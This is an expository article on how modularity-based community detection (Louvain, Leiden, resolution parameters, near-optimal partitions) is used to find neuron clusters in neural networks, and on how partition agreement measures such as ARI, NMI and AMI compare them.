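# Near-optimal partitions of neural networks and the stability of neuron clusters across seeds

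## How neurons are turned into a graph and divided into clusters

Community detection methods, which come from network science, divide a graph of nodes joined by edges into groups with many connections inside them and few between them. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have borrowed these methods to look for modules, which are groups of neurons that do a job together and that a person could examine separately from the rest. They turn the trained network into a graph whose nodes are neurons, then run a program that searches for the division with the highest modularity, a score written Q.

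Two runs of the program may each report five clusters of neurons with almost the same Q, but put many of the neurons in different clusters. A claim that training favours modular structure is much stronger if the same modules appear when somebody repeats the search or the training. If only Q stays about the same, the network may well be easy to divide, but nobody has yet identified its parts.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) builds a graph whose nodes are the 144 attention heads of the language model GPT-2, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Its edges link a head to the later heads that read its output. The search gave five clusters, which the paper describes as stable across ten random seeds. In all ten runs, one cluster of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads (heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the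 text). This is decent evidence that the search did not group them together by luck. But all ten runs used the same graph of the same trained model, so they don't show whether the clusters would change if the edges were drawn differently or the model were trained again.

### Three ways to draw the edges

The most direct way to turn a network into a graph is to use its connection weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) does this for image classifiers. Edges join only neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the learned weight between the two neurons. In convolutional networks, the nodes are channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image. The graph doesn't depend on any data sample, but it discards the sign of each weight, so a strongly positive connection and a strongly negative one look the same.

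A researcher can instead link neurons that are active together. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a paper on how language models process rare words, computes the correlation between each pair of neurons' activations over 1,000 contexts and keeps only the edges with an absolute correlation above 0.1. In *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework for brain network exploratory analysis*, Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues (2021) describe a similar contrast in brain research between structural connectivity, the physical pathways between regions, and functional connectivity, the statistical relation between their activity. The physical pathways hardly change during a scan, while the correlations fluctuate over short periods. Correlation graphs of artificial neurons have a similar weakness, since a different set of texts or images gives different correlations.

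The remaining option is to link neurons that matter for the same outputs. For every prompt, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron contributed to the model's most probable next word. It keeps the top-scoring neurons for each prompt and connects those that often appear in the same top lists. Raw co-occurrence counts are misleading because a neuron that is important for nearly every prompt will co-occur with nearly every other top-scoring neuron.

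These methods can produce different clusters, even within one layer of one network. For *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy, and measured the similarity of neurons in eight ways. Four "upstream" measures count two neurons as similar if they respond alike to the inputs. Four "downstream" measures count them as similar if they affect the output, or the training loss, in related ways. Comparing clusters within the same layer of the same network, they found that measures in the same group usually agreed well, but that upstream and downstream measures agreed little with each other, which they had not expected.

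Lange and colleagues attribute the disagreement entirely to the choice of measure. Their search procedure is random and could have added some of it, but that randomness would also have reduced the agreement within each group, so it can't be the main explanation. A cluster of neurons that respond to the same things is different from a cluster of neurons that push the output in the same direction, so a report of "five modules" means little until the reader knows which kind they are.

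### What Q measures

A partition assigns every node to exactly one cluster. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (Betzel, 2020) lists this among the method's limitations, because a node must be assigned to a cluster even if it fits none, and to only one even if it has two roles. The attribution study just described separately flags "always on" neurons, those among the most important for more than 20% of prompts, and it is hard to say which single cluster such a neuron should join.

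Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, write the score of a partition as

Q = Σ [ e_i/m − (d_i/2m)² ]

where the sum runs over the clusters i. Here m is the number of edges in the whole graph, e_i is the number of edges with both ends in cluster i, and d_i is the total degree of the cluster, which one gets by counting the edges at each of its nodes and adding up. In a weighted graph, sums of edge weights replace the counts. The term e_i/m is thus the share of all edges that lie inside the cluster. The term (d_i/2m)² is the share one would expect by chance: the m edges have 2m ends, a randomly chosen end falls in cluster i with probability d_i/2m, and both ends of an edge fall there with the square of that probability.

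Take six nodes, A to F. A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and one edge joins C to D. There are 7 edges. If each triangle is a cluster, each has 3 internal edges and a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, and Q = 0.357. The documentation of NetworkX, a widely used Python library for graphs, has the same example with the same value. Some other partitions of this graph do worse:

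| Partition | Edges inside clusters | Q |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, DEF | 6 | 0.357 |
| AB, CDEF | 5 | 0.122 |
| AB, CD, EF | 3 | 0.082 |
| ABCDEF | 7 | 0 |
| Six single nodes | 0 | −0.173 |

Putting everything in one cluster captures all the edges and still scores zero, because chance would capture them all too.

The chance term is questionable when the nodes are neurons. It assumes that an edge leaving one node could end at any other, with high-degree nodes more likely to receive it. This is false in a graph of connection weights, where edges run only between adjacent layers. The false assumption may partly explain a failure described in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), a study of networks trained by reinforcement learning. The standard search wrongly split modules that spanned several layers, and a modified version was needed to recover them. Lange and colleagues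 raise a related doubt about similarity graphs, where it isn't obvious how similar two neurons must be for the similarity to count as "surprising".

Nor does a high Q establish that modules exist. Betzel points out that purely random graphs can score well through chance fluctuations. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, and found that trained networks were often, though not always, easier to divide than their shuffled copies. (They used a related score, the normalised cut, which is low when little edge weight leaves each cluster relative to its total degree. Their results don't transfer to Q automatically.)

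### How Louvain and Leiden search

A graph with six nodes has 203 possible partitions, and a computer can score them all, while a graph with twenty has about 52 trillion. A clever method might not need to score most of them, but Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that maximising Q exactly is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the graph's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Practical programs therefore look for a good partition without guaranteeing that it is the best.

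The most popular of them is Louvain, which *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced to handle graphs with millions of nodes.

1. Put every node in a cluster of its own.
2. Visit the nodes one after another. For each, compute how much Q would change if the node joined the cluster of each of its neighbours, and make the move with the largest gain, provided the gain is positive.
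3. Keep going round until no single move raises Q.
4. Collapse each cluster into one node, add up the edge weights between clusters, and start again from the first step on this smaller graph. Stop when nothing improves.

Suppose the program visits C first in the two-triangle graph. Joining A or B would raise Q by 0.082, and joining D would raise it by only 0.051. A and B are tied, so a tie-breaking rule decides between them. If C joins A, the program later moves A to B, because joining B gives a larger gain (0.102) than staying with C. C is then alone until the next round, when it joins A and B for a gain of 0.163. In this graph, every visiting order ends at the two triangles. In larger graphs, different orders often end at different partitions, because an early move changes the gains available to later nodes and the search stops at the first local maximum it reaches.

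The order in which the algorithm visits nodes introduces randomness. Revisiting the method fifteen years later in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) number the nodes at random and visit them in that sequence. NetworkX also shuffles the nodes and warns users that the order can affect the final output. The 2008 paper had already noted this dependence, but reported that in preliminary tests the order made no significant difference to the modularity obtained. This result doesn't show that the same nodes were grouped together each time, because very different partitions may have nearly equal modularity.

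Leiden is a later algorithm that fixes a flaw in Louvain. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, noticed that Louvain can move a node that was the only link between two parts of its old cluster. The two parts then remain one cluster even though no path inside it connects them, and Louvain can't split the cluster after collapsing it into a single node. In their experiments, up to 16% of Louvain's clusters were disconnected in this way, and up to 25% were badly connected.

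Leiden adds a refinement step before the collapse. Within each cluster, the program starts again from single nodes and merges them into well-connected subclusters. These subclusters become the nodes of the smaller graph, so later rounds can still separate them. This guarantees connected clusters, but the output still depends on chance, if anything more than before. Leiden queues the nodes in random order, and during refinement it also picks each merge at random from those that raise the score, with larger gains more likely. Traag and colleagues chose random merges because always taking the largest gain can make some optimal partitions impossible to reach.

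### The resolution parameter

Most programs let the user set a resolution parameter, γ, which multiplies the chance term:

Q(γ) = Σ [ e_i/m − γ(d_i/2m)² ]

With γ = 1, this is ordinary modularity. A smaller γ weakens the penalty on large clusters and gives fewer, bigger ones, while a larger γ does the opposite. In the two-triangle example, the best partition is a single cluster when γ is below 2/7 (about 0.29) and the two triangles when γ is between 2/7 and 7/3 (about 2.33). Above 7/3, C and D break away from their triangles.

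A graph with obvious structure should ideally give such a wide range. In other graphs, the clusters change more readily with γ. Betzel gives the example of a network that divides into two, three and four clusters at γ = 0.5, 0.75 and 1 respectively. Papers that never mention γ have implicitly chosen γ = 1, but Betzel stresses that there is nothing special about that value.

γ has a different meaning in the Constant Potts Model, another score that Leiden can optimise instead of Q. This score compares the edges inside a cluster with γ times the number of node pairs in it, so γ acts as a minimum density and its values are not comparable with those used for modularity. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* uses this score on the grounds that no single resolution suits every mechanism. It runs Leiden over a grid of γ values and pools all the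 clusters found. The pooled clusters may overlap, so they are a set of candidate groups rather than a partition, and the question of whether "the partition" reproduces would need rephrasing.

### Three things that can change between runs

Two sets of neuron clusters can differ because of the search seed, the construction of the graph, or the training seed. Stability under one of these is weak evidence of stability under the others, and papers don't always make clear which one they varied.

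The search seed is the random seed of the clustering program, with the graph held fixed, and it takes the least computation to vary. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) clusters a graph of co-activations in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few of many subnetworks. It reports its main results for seed 0 and runs with seeds 1, 2 and 42 in an appendix. Fixing the seed makes a program return the same clusters every time, which is convenient for checking code but isn't evidence that the clusters are stable. *No Clustering, No Routing* runs Louvain with 100 seeds and keeps the partition with the highest Q "to ensure robustness". This protects against an unlucky search but doesn't show whether that partition resembles the other 99. Betzel advises against preferring a partition because of a small advantage in Q, since the edges are usually noisy.

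The construction of the graph covers every choice the researcher makes before the search starts: the sample of data, the definition of an edge, the threshold below which edges are deleted, and γ. *Router Prior Bias* keeps the heaviest 10% of edges and repeats the analysis with 5%, 15% and 20%. Lange and colleagues' results suggest that the definition of an edge can matter a great deal, which running the search with more seeds would not have revealed.

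The training seed sets the network's initial weights, the order of its training data, or both. Filan and colleagues trained five networks for each of their main small-network conditions, and Lange and colleagues trained nine for each of 30 settings. Clusters are much harder to compare across such networks than Q, which is a single number for each network. Neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, so researchers first have to work out which neurons correspond.

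## Why many different partitions have almost the same score

Changing the search seed can give a different partition with the same Q only if the graph has several high-scoring partitions. Good and colleagues argue that graphs usually have an enormous number of them, a property they call degeneracy, and their argument relies on little more than the formula for Q.

### What it costs to merge two clusters

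Take any partition and merge clusters i and j, leaving the rest alone. The e_ij edges that ran between them are now internal, which adds e_ij/m to Q. The chance term grows too, because (d_i + d_j)² is larger than d_i² + d_j² by 2d_i d_j. Dividing this by (2m)² gives the total change:

ΔQ = e_ij/m − d_i d_j/(2m²)

For the two triangles of the previous section, this is 1/7 − 49/98 = −0.357, so merging them loses the whole score.

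If the graph consists of k groups with equal total degree, each group has degree 2m/k and the chance term becomes 2/k². Merging two groups therefore lowers the score by at most 2/k², and by that much only if no edge joins them. This limit is 0.5 for two groups, 0.08 for five, and 0.005 for 20. If the best partition has 20 groups and scores 0.8, a partition that wrongly merges two of them may still score 0.795.

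### How many such partitions there are

Good and colleagues show that the number of near-optimal partitions lies between 2^(k−1) and the kth Bell number, which is the number of ways to partition k objects. This can be too many for a researcher to list.

The lower bound comes from a "string", in which the groups stand in a row and a single edge joins each group to the next. A partition that keeps every group whole can cut or keep each of the k−1 connecting edges, so there are 2^(k−1) such partitions, or 524,288 for 20 groups. The upper bound comes from a graph in which every group has a link to every other, so any grouping of the groups counts. For 20 groups there are 52 trillion, the same figure as for a graph of 20 nodes, because each group is treated as a single node. With three groups A, B and C, the string has four partitions, and the fully connected graph has one more, which puts A with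 C and leaves B alone.

These figures overstate the number of real near-ties, because the limit of 2/k² applies to a single merger and the losses add up. Both counts include the partition that puts everything in one cluster, which scores zero. A safer count for the string allows groups to merge only in neighbouring pairs. Twenty groups then have 10,946 partitions, and none loses more than 0.05 because none involves more than ten mergers. This smaller count also grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.6 for each added group, so the argument still holds.

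The best partition therefore becomes harder to identify as a graph gains modules, because each extra module reduces how much a wrong merger lowers the score and increases the number of possible wrong mergers. The best partition of a graph with two well-separated modules has no close competitor, but with a hundred such modules it has astronomically many. High-scoring partitions mostly keep the modules whole and differ in which ones they group together.

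Good and colleagues use the large number of high-scoring partitions to explain why many different search methods reach high scores on an NP-hard problem, and why those methods disagree about the clusters. A search can easily find one of these partitions. For a graph with many modules, we should therefore expect ten runs to agree on Q to two decimal places, whether or not they found the same clusters.

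### A ring of cliques

In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy used a graph that makes the near-ties easy to count. A clique is a group of nodes in which every node has an edge to every other. In the version that Good and colleagues analyse, 24 cliques of five nodes form a ring, with a single edge between each clique and the next. Each clique has 10 internal edges and a total degree of 22, and the graph has 264 edges.

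Splitting this graph into its 24 cliques, the modules anyone would pick out from a drawing, scores 0.8674, but merging the cliques into 12 adjacent pairs scores 0.8712. Neighbouring cliques have one edge between them, slightly more than the 22 × 22/528 = 0.92 expected by chance, so each merger raises Q by 0.0003.

This is the resolution limit, which means that the partition with the highest Q can miss clear modules if they are small compared with the whole graph. With fewer than 22 cliques in the ring, the expected number of edges between neighbours is above one, and keeping the cliques separate gives the higher Q. With more than 22, it is below one, and merging them in pairs gives the higher Q, even though the cliques themselves are the same. Good and colleagues trace the effect to the assumption that an edge leaving a cluster could end anywhere in the graph. The larger the graph, the fewer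 edges are expected between two particular clusters, so a single edge exceeds that number by more.

There are also two ways to pair adjacent cliques. One partition joins clique 1 to 2, 3 to 4, and so on. The other joins 2 to 3, 4 to 5, and finally 24 to 1. Both have exactly the same Q, which no other partition beats, yet every clique has a different partner in each. Massen and Doye, in *Thermodynamics of Community Structure*, describe the same effect in a regular lattice, where shifting all the cluster boundaries by one step gives a new partition with an identical score.

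Many more partitions lie just below these two:

| Partition of the ring | Ways to draw it | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pairs | 2 | 0.8712 |
| 6 pairs, 12 single cliques | 24,752 | 0.8693 |
| 1 pair, 22 single cliques | 24 | 0.8677 |
| 24 single cliques | 1 | 0.8674 |
| 8 triples | 3 | 0.8447 |

The ring has 103,682 partitions in which every cluster is a single clique or a pair of adjacent cliques, and they all score between 0.8674 and 0.8712. In a ring of exactly 22 cliques, merging two adjacent cliques does not change the score, so all 39,603 such partitions tie.

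A search can easily stop at one of the mixed partitions. If it pairs clique 1 with 2 and clique 4 with 5, clique 3 has no unpaired neighbour. Joining either pair would lower Q by 0.003, so clique 3 stays alone. Which cliques stay alone depends on which ones the program visits first, and therefore on the search seed.

Physicists call a partition metastable if no single move improves it but a better partition exists elsewhere. *Counting the number of metastable states in the modularity landscape* (2018) studies the simpler problem of dividing a graph in two, where a move transfers one node to the other side. Restarting the search from different places will find the best partition if there are few metastable partitions, but no practical number of restarts is enough if their number grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

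Real graphs are less regular than the ring, and they have nodes that are connected almost equally strongly to two clusters. In *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection*, Morea (2026) built a ring of 50 cliques with extra nodes bridging them and some random edges. He ran Louvain until it had almost stopped producing new partitions, then held the stable nodes fixed and tried every feasible assignment of the others. This found many high-scoring partitions that Louvain had missed. The paper also reports that some of them can beat Louvain's best score, but its filter kept any partition that beat Louvain's average, so the evidence that many alternatives exist is stronger than the evidence that repeated Louvain runs miss the highest-scoring partitions.

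Ambiguous nodes of this kind are less troubling than the two ways of pairing cliques. If ten nodes could each be placed in either of two clusters with little effect on the score, there would be about a thousand partitions with nearly equal scores, but they would differ only in where they place those ten nodes.

### Clusters inside clusters

The near-ties can be closer still if modules contain smaller modules. Suppose the best partition has a cluster made of subgroups a and b, and another made of c and d. Now swap partners, so that a joins c and b joins d. Good and colleagues work out the change as

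ΔQ = [(e_ac + e_bd) − (e_ab + e_cd)]/m − (d_a − d_d)(d_c − d_b)/(2m²)

If the four subgroups have equal degree, the last term is zero, and the change in score depends only on how many more edges the original partners share than the new ones. In a graph of 1,000 edges, with 12 edges between each pair of original partners and 10 between each pair of new ones, the swap lowers the score by 0.004, even though each cluster exchanges half of its contents.

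Good and colleagues generated graphs of 256 nodes with modules nested inside modules and sampled about 1,200 partitions. Nearly all the high-scoring partitions mixed subgroups from different levels of the hierarchy. Even a graph without a designed hierarchy can behave like this, because the resolution limit produces clusters that are unions of smaller groups, such as the pairs of cliques in the ring.

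This makes it hard to apply the 2/k² formula to a published result. If the five clusters in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* were the basic groups and had equal degree, merging two of them could lower the score by as much as 0.08, and few other partitions would score nearly as well. But each cluster could be a union of smaller groups that could be combined in other ways for almost the same score. Fortunato and Barthélemy point out that one can't tell which is true from the partition alone and has to look inside each cluster.

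### Whether the resolution parameter helps

With a resolution parameter γ, the greatest possible loss from a merger becomes 2γ/k². The number of near-ties therefore falls as γ rises. In the ring of 24 cliques, any γ above about 1.09 makes the separate cliques the best partition, so the exact tie between the two pairings no longer matters.

But even at γ = 2, there are 24 ways to merge one pair of neighbours, and each lowers the score by only 0.003. Good and colleagues note that for any fixed γ, many graphs will still have severe degeneracy. It was also easy to pick a suitable γ for the ring because the correct partition was known in advance, which isn't the case when a researcher is looking for unknown modules in a neural network.

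### Dense weighted graphs

Neuron graphs are often dense and weighted. In a fully connected layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and most pairs of neurons have at least slightly correlated activity. Good and colleagues expect such graphs to have more near-ties, partly because they are closer to a fully connected graph, where the Bell number gives the number of possible partitions.

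They also give an example that separates this problem from the resolution limit. It keeps the ring's cliques but removes the single edges between neighbours and spreads the same total weight evenly over links between all pairs of cliques. The observed weight between two cliques is now always below the chance level, so merging them always lowers the score and the resolution limit disappears. The near-ties remain, because with 24 cliques there are 276 pairs to merge, and each merger lowers the score by 0.0031.

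However, the jump from 24 neighbouring pairs to 276 linked pairs makes the dense graph look much worse than it is, because Good and colleagues don't count mergers of cliques with no edge between them. In the original ring, such a merger lowers the score by 0.0035, hardly more than a merger does in the dense version.

Their other, more convincing reason is that edge weights can reduce the penalty for merging particular clusters. If the graph has k groups of equal degree, and the weight between two of them is a fraction r of that expected by chance, merging those two lowers the score by (1 − r) × 2/k². This loss is close to its maximum for clearly separated cliques, where r is small, and close to zero in a diffuse graph, where r is close to 1. Even with only five clusters, r = 0.9 reduces the loss from 0.08 to 0.008. A dense neuron graph may therefore have many near-ties without having many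 modules.

Measurement error can also determine which partition scores highest. Morea took a real weighted network of research collaborations and rounded its edge weights to two or three decimals. Many different partitions tied exactly at two decimals, and some of the ties broke at three. He notes that differences in Q of around 0.00001 can depend on the rounding. *No Clustering, No Routing* estimates its correlations from 1,000 contexts, which gives each one a sampling error of roughly 0.03 if the contexts are independent. The third decimal of such an edge weight is noise, so a partition that scores highest only because of that decimal is not meaningfully better than the others.

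### A peak or a plateau

Massen and Doye had earlier studied a network that seemed to have a single best partition. They sampled partitions with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a "temperature" borrowed from physics. At high T, partitions are about equally likely. As T falls, the sample concentrates on those with the highest scores. For a network of chemical reactions in the bacterium *E. coli*, trimmed to 304 nodes, the sampled partitions became identical as T approached zero. They concluded that one partition dominated and that its communities were therefore significant.

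Good and colleagues call the apparent conflict with their result "a red herring". The number of near-optimal partitions depends on the number of groups, while the total number of partitions depends on the number of nodes, and there are far more nodes than groups. The ring has 103,682 partitions made of single cliques and pairs, out of more than 10^100 possible partitions of its 120 nodes. High-scoring partitions can therefore be very numerous and still look like a sharp peak among all the others.

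This doesn't fully answer the *E. coli* result, because sampling at a low temperature has already filtered out the poor partitions. But such sampling can also single out one partition when others score almost as well. If two partitions differ in Q by only 0.001, the better one is about 22,000 times as likely to appear at T = 0.0001. At a low enough temperature, one partition will dominate unless there is an exact tie. Massen and Doye saw this in their random graphs, each of which had a unique best partition but many competitors at slightly higher temperatures. The behaviour at those temperatures is more informative. In the *E. coli* network, some communities held together there while others broke up and merged.

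Later researchers have mostly agreed with Good and colleagues. *Selecting representative community partitions under modularity degeneracy* (2026) proposes a way to choose one partition from many, and assumes that the best partition typically lies on a plateau of near-optimal ones.

### Near-ties in graphs without modules

So far, the near-ties have come from rearranging groups that really exist. Random graphs have them too, for a different reason.

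In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral consider a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair is joined with probability 0.02. If one divides the nodes into seven equal groups without looking at the edges, each group should contain about 8 edges. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some capture far more edges by chance, and the best division typically has about 36 in each group. Its Q is about 0.49, even though the graph has no modules.

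Their calculation also suggests why other partitions will score almost as well as the best one. They estimate how many partitions of a random graph have a given number of internal edges, and take the best score to be the one at which this estimate falls to one. At slightly lower scores, the expected number of partitions is greater than one, and it grows as the score falls. A random graph has no real groups, so these partitions may have little in common.

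Partitions with almost the same score can differ even in the relative sizes of their clusters. Radicchi, Lancichinetti and Ramasco (2010), in *Combinatorial approach to Modularity*, calculated the modularity score, Q, of three-way divisions of random graphs with 100 edges. Among the top 5% of scores, they found a wide region in which large changes to the relative sizes of the clusters made little difference to the average Q.

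A partition of a random graph can score higher than the true partition of a modular graph. Zhang and Moore (2014), in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity*, compared two graphs of 5,000 nodes with an average of three edges per node. One was purely random, and a search found a partition with Q = 0.391. The other had two planted communities that are easy to detect, but the true partition scored only 0.333. Searching the second graph for a higher Q finds a partition that matches the true communities less well. Zhang and Moore recommend looking for the consensus of many high-scoring partitions instead of the single best one.

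Both of these examples are sparse, and chance produces lower scores in dense graphs. Guimerà and colleagues estimate that the highest Q in large random graphs falls as the average degree to the power −2/3. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* finds a slower decline, in which quadrupling every node's degree halves the highest Q. On either estimate, a Q of 0.4 is harder to reach by chance in a dense neuron graph than in a sparse one. Deleting weak edges, as several of the neural network studies do, makes the graph sparser and so raises the score that chance alone can reach.

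Researchers disagree about how damaging this degeneracy is. Peixoto (2021), in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, regards it as a kind of overfitting, since the highest-scoring partition may depend on accidental details of the data, and he advises against maximising modularity at all. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats degeneracy and the resolution limit as reasons for caution that don't invalidate modularity. Peixoto's advice seems right if the only evidence for a set of clusters is that they maximise Q. But near-optimal partitions of the ring still keep the five nodes of each clique together, whereas those of a random graph may have almost no groupings in common. One has to compare a neuron graph's near-optimal partitions to find out which case it resembles.

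## Measuring how far two partitions agree

To compare near-optimal partitions, a researcher needs a number for how alike two partitions are. There are plenty to choose from. Gates, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *On comparing clusterings*, cite a list of 22 that work by counting pairs of nodes, and other families exist besides. The choice matters, because different scores can give very different numbers for the same two partitions. The two tied ways of pairing neighbouring cliques in the ring of 24 score 0.40 on one popular measure and 0.72 on another. (The scores for the ring and for the other small examples below are direct calculations from the published formulas, not results from the papers cited.)

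### The contingency table

A clustering program numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 3 in one run need not correspond to cluster 3 in the next. Twelve clusters can be numbered in about 479 million ways, all describing the same partition. Checking whether each node kept its label would therefore reveal very little about how far two partitions agree.

Comparing two partitions usually starts with a contingency table, which has a row for each cluster of the first partition and a column for each cluster of the second. The entry n_ij is the number of nodes in both row cluster i and column cluster j. The row totals a_i and column totals b_j are the cluster sizes, and all the entries sum to N, the number of nodes. Renumbering the clusters only reorders the rows and columns.

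The ring has 120 nodes, five in each clique. Call the two ways of pairing the cliques "tilings", since each covers the ring with clusters of equal size. The first tiling pairs clique 1 with clique 2, and the second pairs it with clique 24. The top of their table looks like this:

| | B1 (cliques 2, 3) | B2 (4, 5) | B3 (6, 7) | B4 to B11 | B12 (24, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (cliques 1, 2) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
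| A2 (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A3 (5, 6) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The pattern continues for all twelve rows. Each cluster has ten nodes and shares five with each of two clusters in the other tiling.

One could pair each cluster with the cluster it overlaps most and count the nodes that agree. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, describe two such scores. One adds up the overlaps between best partners, which gives 0.5 for the tilings. The other counts a node as correct only if it still shares a cluster with at least half of the other members of its original cluster. Every node in the ring stays with only four of those nine members, so this score is 0. They also object that such matching ignores where the nodes outside the best overlap go, so the score is the same whether those nodes all move to one cluster or scatter across ten.

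### Counting pairs of nodes

The Rand index, which dates from 1971, avoids matching clusters by looking at pairs of nodes. Two partitions agree on a pair if both put the two nodes together or both keep them apart. The ring has 7,140 pairs. Each tiling puts 12 × 45 = 540 of them in the same cluster. The two tilings agree in putting 24 × 10 = 240 pairs together and in keeping 6,300 apart, so

Rand index = (240 + 6,300)/7,140 = 0.92

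Most of this apparently excellent agreement comes from pairs of neurons that almost any two partitions into twelve clusters would keep apart. Fortunato and Hric point out that such pairs typically keep the Rand index in a narrow range just below 1.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which Hubert and Arabie proposed in 1985, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It follows a general recipe for correcting a score:

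corrected score = (score − expected score)/(maximum score − expected score)

A corrected score is 1 for identical partitions, 0 on average for random ones, and negative for partitions that agree less than random ones do. For the expected score, Hubert and Arabie imagine shuffling the nodes among the clusters while keeping every cluster's size. Write C(x, 2) = x(x − 1)/2 for the number of pairs among x nodes, and let T = Σ C(n_ij, 2), S_A = Σ C(a_i, 2), S_B = Σ C(b_j, 2) and P = C(N, 2). Then

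ARI = (T − S_A S_B/P) / (½(S_A + S_B) − S_A S_B/P)

For the tilings, T is 240, and S_A and S_B are both 540. Shuffling would leave an average of 540 × 540/7,140 = 40.8 pairs together in both partitions, so ARI is (240 − 40.8)/(540 − 40.8) = 0.40.

Chavez, Valencia and colleagues (2010), in *Complex networks*, recommend ARI for comparing the modules found in recordings of brain activity, partly because it can handle partitions with different numbers of clusters. Its main weakness is that large clusters dominate the result, because it counts pairs of nodes. A cluster of 60 nodes contains 1,770 pairs, while a cluster of five contains only 10.

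Suppose a partition of 120 nodes has one cluster of 60 and twelve clusters of five. A second partition keeps the large cluster but rearranges the small ones so that no two nodes that shared a small cluster stay together. The ARI is 0.91, even though twelve of the thirteen original clusters are gone. If the second partition instead keeps the twelve small clusters and splits the large one in half, the ARI is only 0.62.

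The score also depends on parts of the graph where the two partitions agree. If both partitions in the first comparison instead divided the unchanged 60 nodes into twelve clusters of five, they would still disagree about the same nodes in the same way, but ARI would fall from 0.91 to 0.48. Fortunato and Hric consider this a disadvantage of adjusted scores in general.

### Counting information

Another family of scores asks how much a node's cluster in one partition reveals about its cluster in the other. The entropy of a partition,

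H(A) = −Σ (a_i/N) log₂(a_i/N),

is the average number of bits needed to specify the cluster of a randomly chosen node. With twelve equal clusters, it is log₂ 12 = 3.585 bits. The joint entropy H(A, B) applies the same formula to the cells of the contingency table. The mutual information is then

I(A, B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

Knowing a node's cluster in the first tiling rules out ten of the twelve clusters in the second. The remaining two are equally likely, so choosing between them takes one more bit. The first tiling therefore provides 2.585 of the 3.585 bits needed to identify the node's cluster in the second.

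Mutual information has no fixed maximum, so researchers usually divide it by another quantity to get a score between 0 and 1, called normalised mutual information (NMI). They most often divide by the average of the two entropies, which gives 2.585/3.585 = 0.72 for the tilings. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) lists six possible denominators, including the smaller entropy, the larger entropy, their geometric mean and log N. The choice hardly matters for the tilings, except that log N gives 0.37. It matters more when the partitions have different entropies. For a tiling and the partition into 24 single cliques, dividing by the smaller entropy gives 1, the average gives 0.88, and the larger entropy gives 0.78.

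NMI and ARI measure the same disagreement between the tilings in different ways. ARI measures how many of the other nodes in a node's cluster stay with it from one tiling to the other. Here four out of nine do, or 44%, and the correction for chance lowers this to 0.40. NMI measures how far knowing a node's cluster in one tiling narrows down its cluster in the other. Here it narrows twelve possibilities to two, which removes most of the uncertainty. The gap between the two scores widens as the graph grows. In a ring of 2,000 cliques, the tilings would disagree about each node exactly as they do here, and ARI would be 0.44, but NMI would be 0.90.

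A more serious problem is that NMI also rises with the number of clusters when the partitions have nothing to do with each other. The following averages are for pairs of random partitions of 120 nodes into equal clusters:

| Clusters | Nodes in each | Average NMI of two random partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 |

When partitions have many small clusters, knowing a node's cluster in one nearly identifies the node, and therefore its cluster in the other. This raises normalized mutual information (NMI) even between unrelated partitions, which *FastAMI* (2023) describes as a bias towards more granular clusterings. Gates, Wood and colleagues compared a partition of 1,024 elements into 32 equal clusters with random partitions, and found that NMI rose with the number of random clusters under four different denominators.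 An NMI of 0.5 between two sets of neuron clusters could therefore be strong evidence of agreement or no evidence at all, depending on how many clusters there are.

### Correcting mutual information for chance

The adjusted mutual information (AMI) of Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010) applies the recipe behind ARI to mutual information. It again shuffles the nodes while keeping the cluster sizes. The overlap between a cluster of size a and a cluster of size b then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the chance that a cards dealt from a pack of N include exactly n of b marked ones. Averaging over all possible overlaps gives

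E[I] = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_n (n/N) log₂(nN/(a_i b_j)) × C(b_j, n) C(N − b_j, a_i − n)/C(N, a_i)

For the tilings, this is 0.87 bits. So AMI is (2.585 − 0.873)/(3.585 − 0.873) = 0.63. (AMI also needs a maximum, for which the choices are the same as for NMI. This calculation uses the average entropy.)

The tilings thus have an ARI of 0.40 and an AMI of 0.63, even though both scores use the same shuffling to correct for chance. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) relates the two scores through a family of adjusted information scores with an adjustable exponent, in which ARI is the member with exponent 2. The gap therefore comes from ARI counting pairs and AMI counting bits. A threshold such as "above 0.6 is good" from a paper that uses AMI doesn't carry over to ARI.

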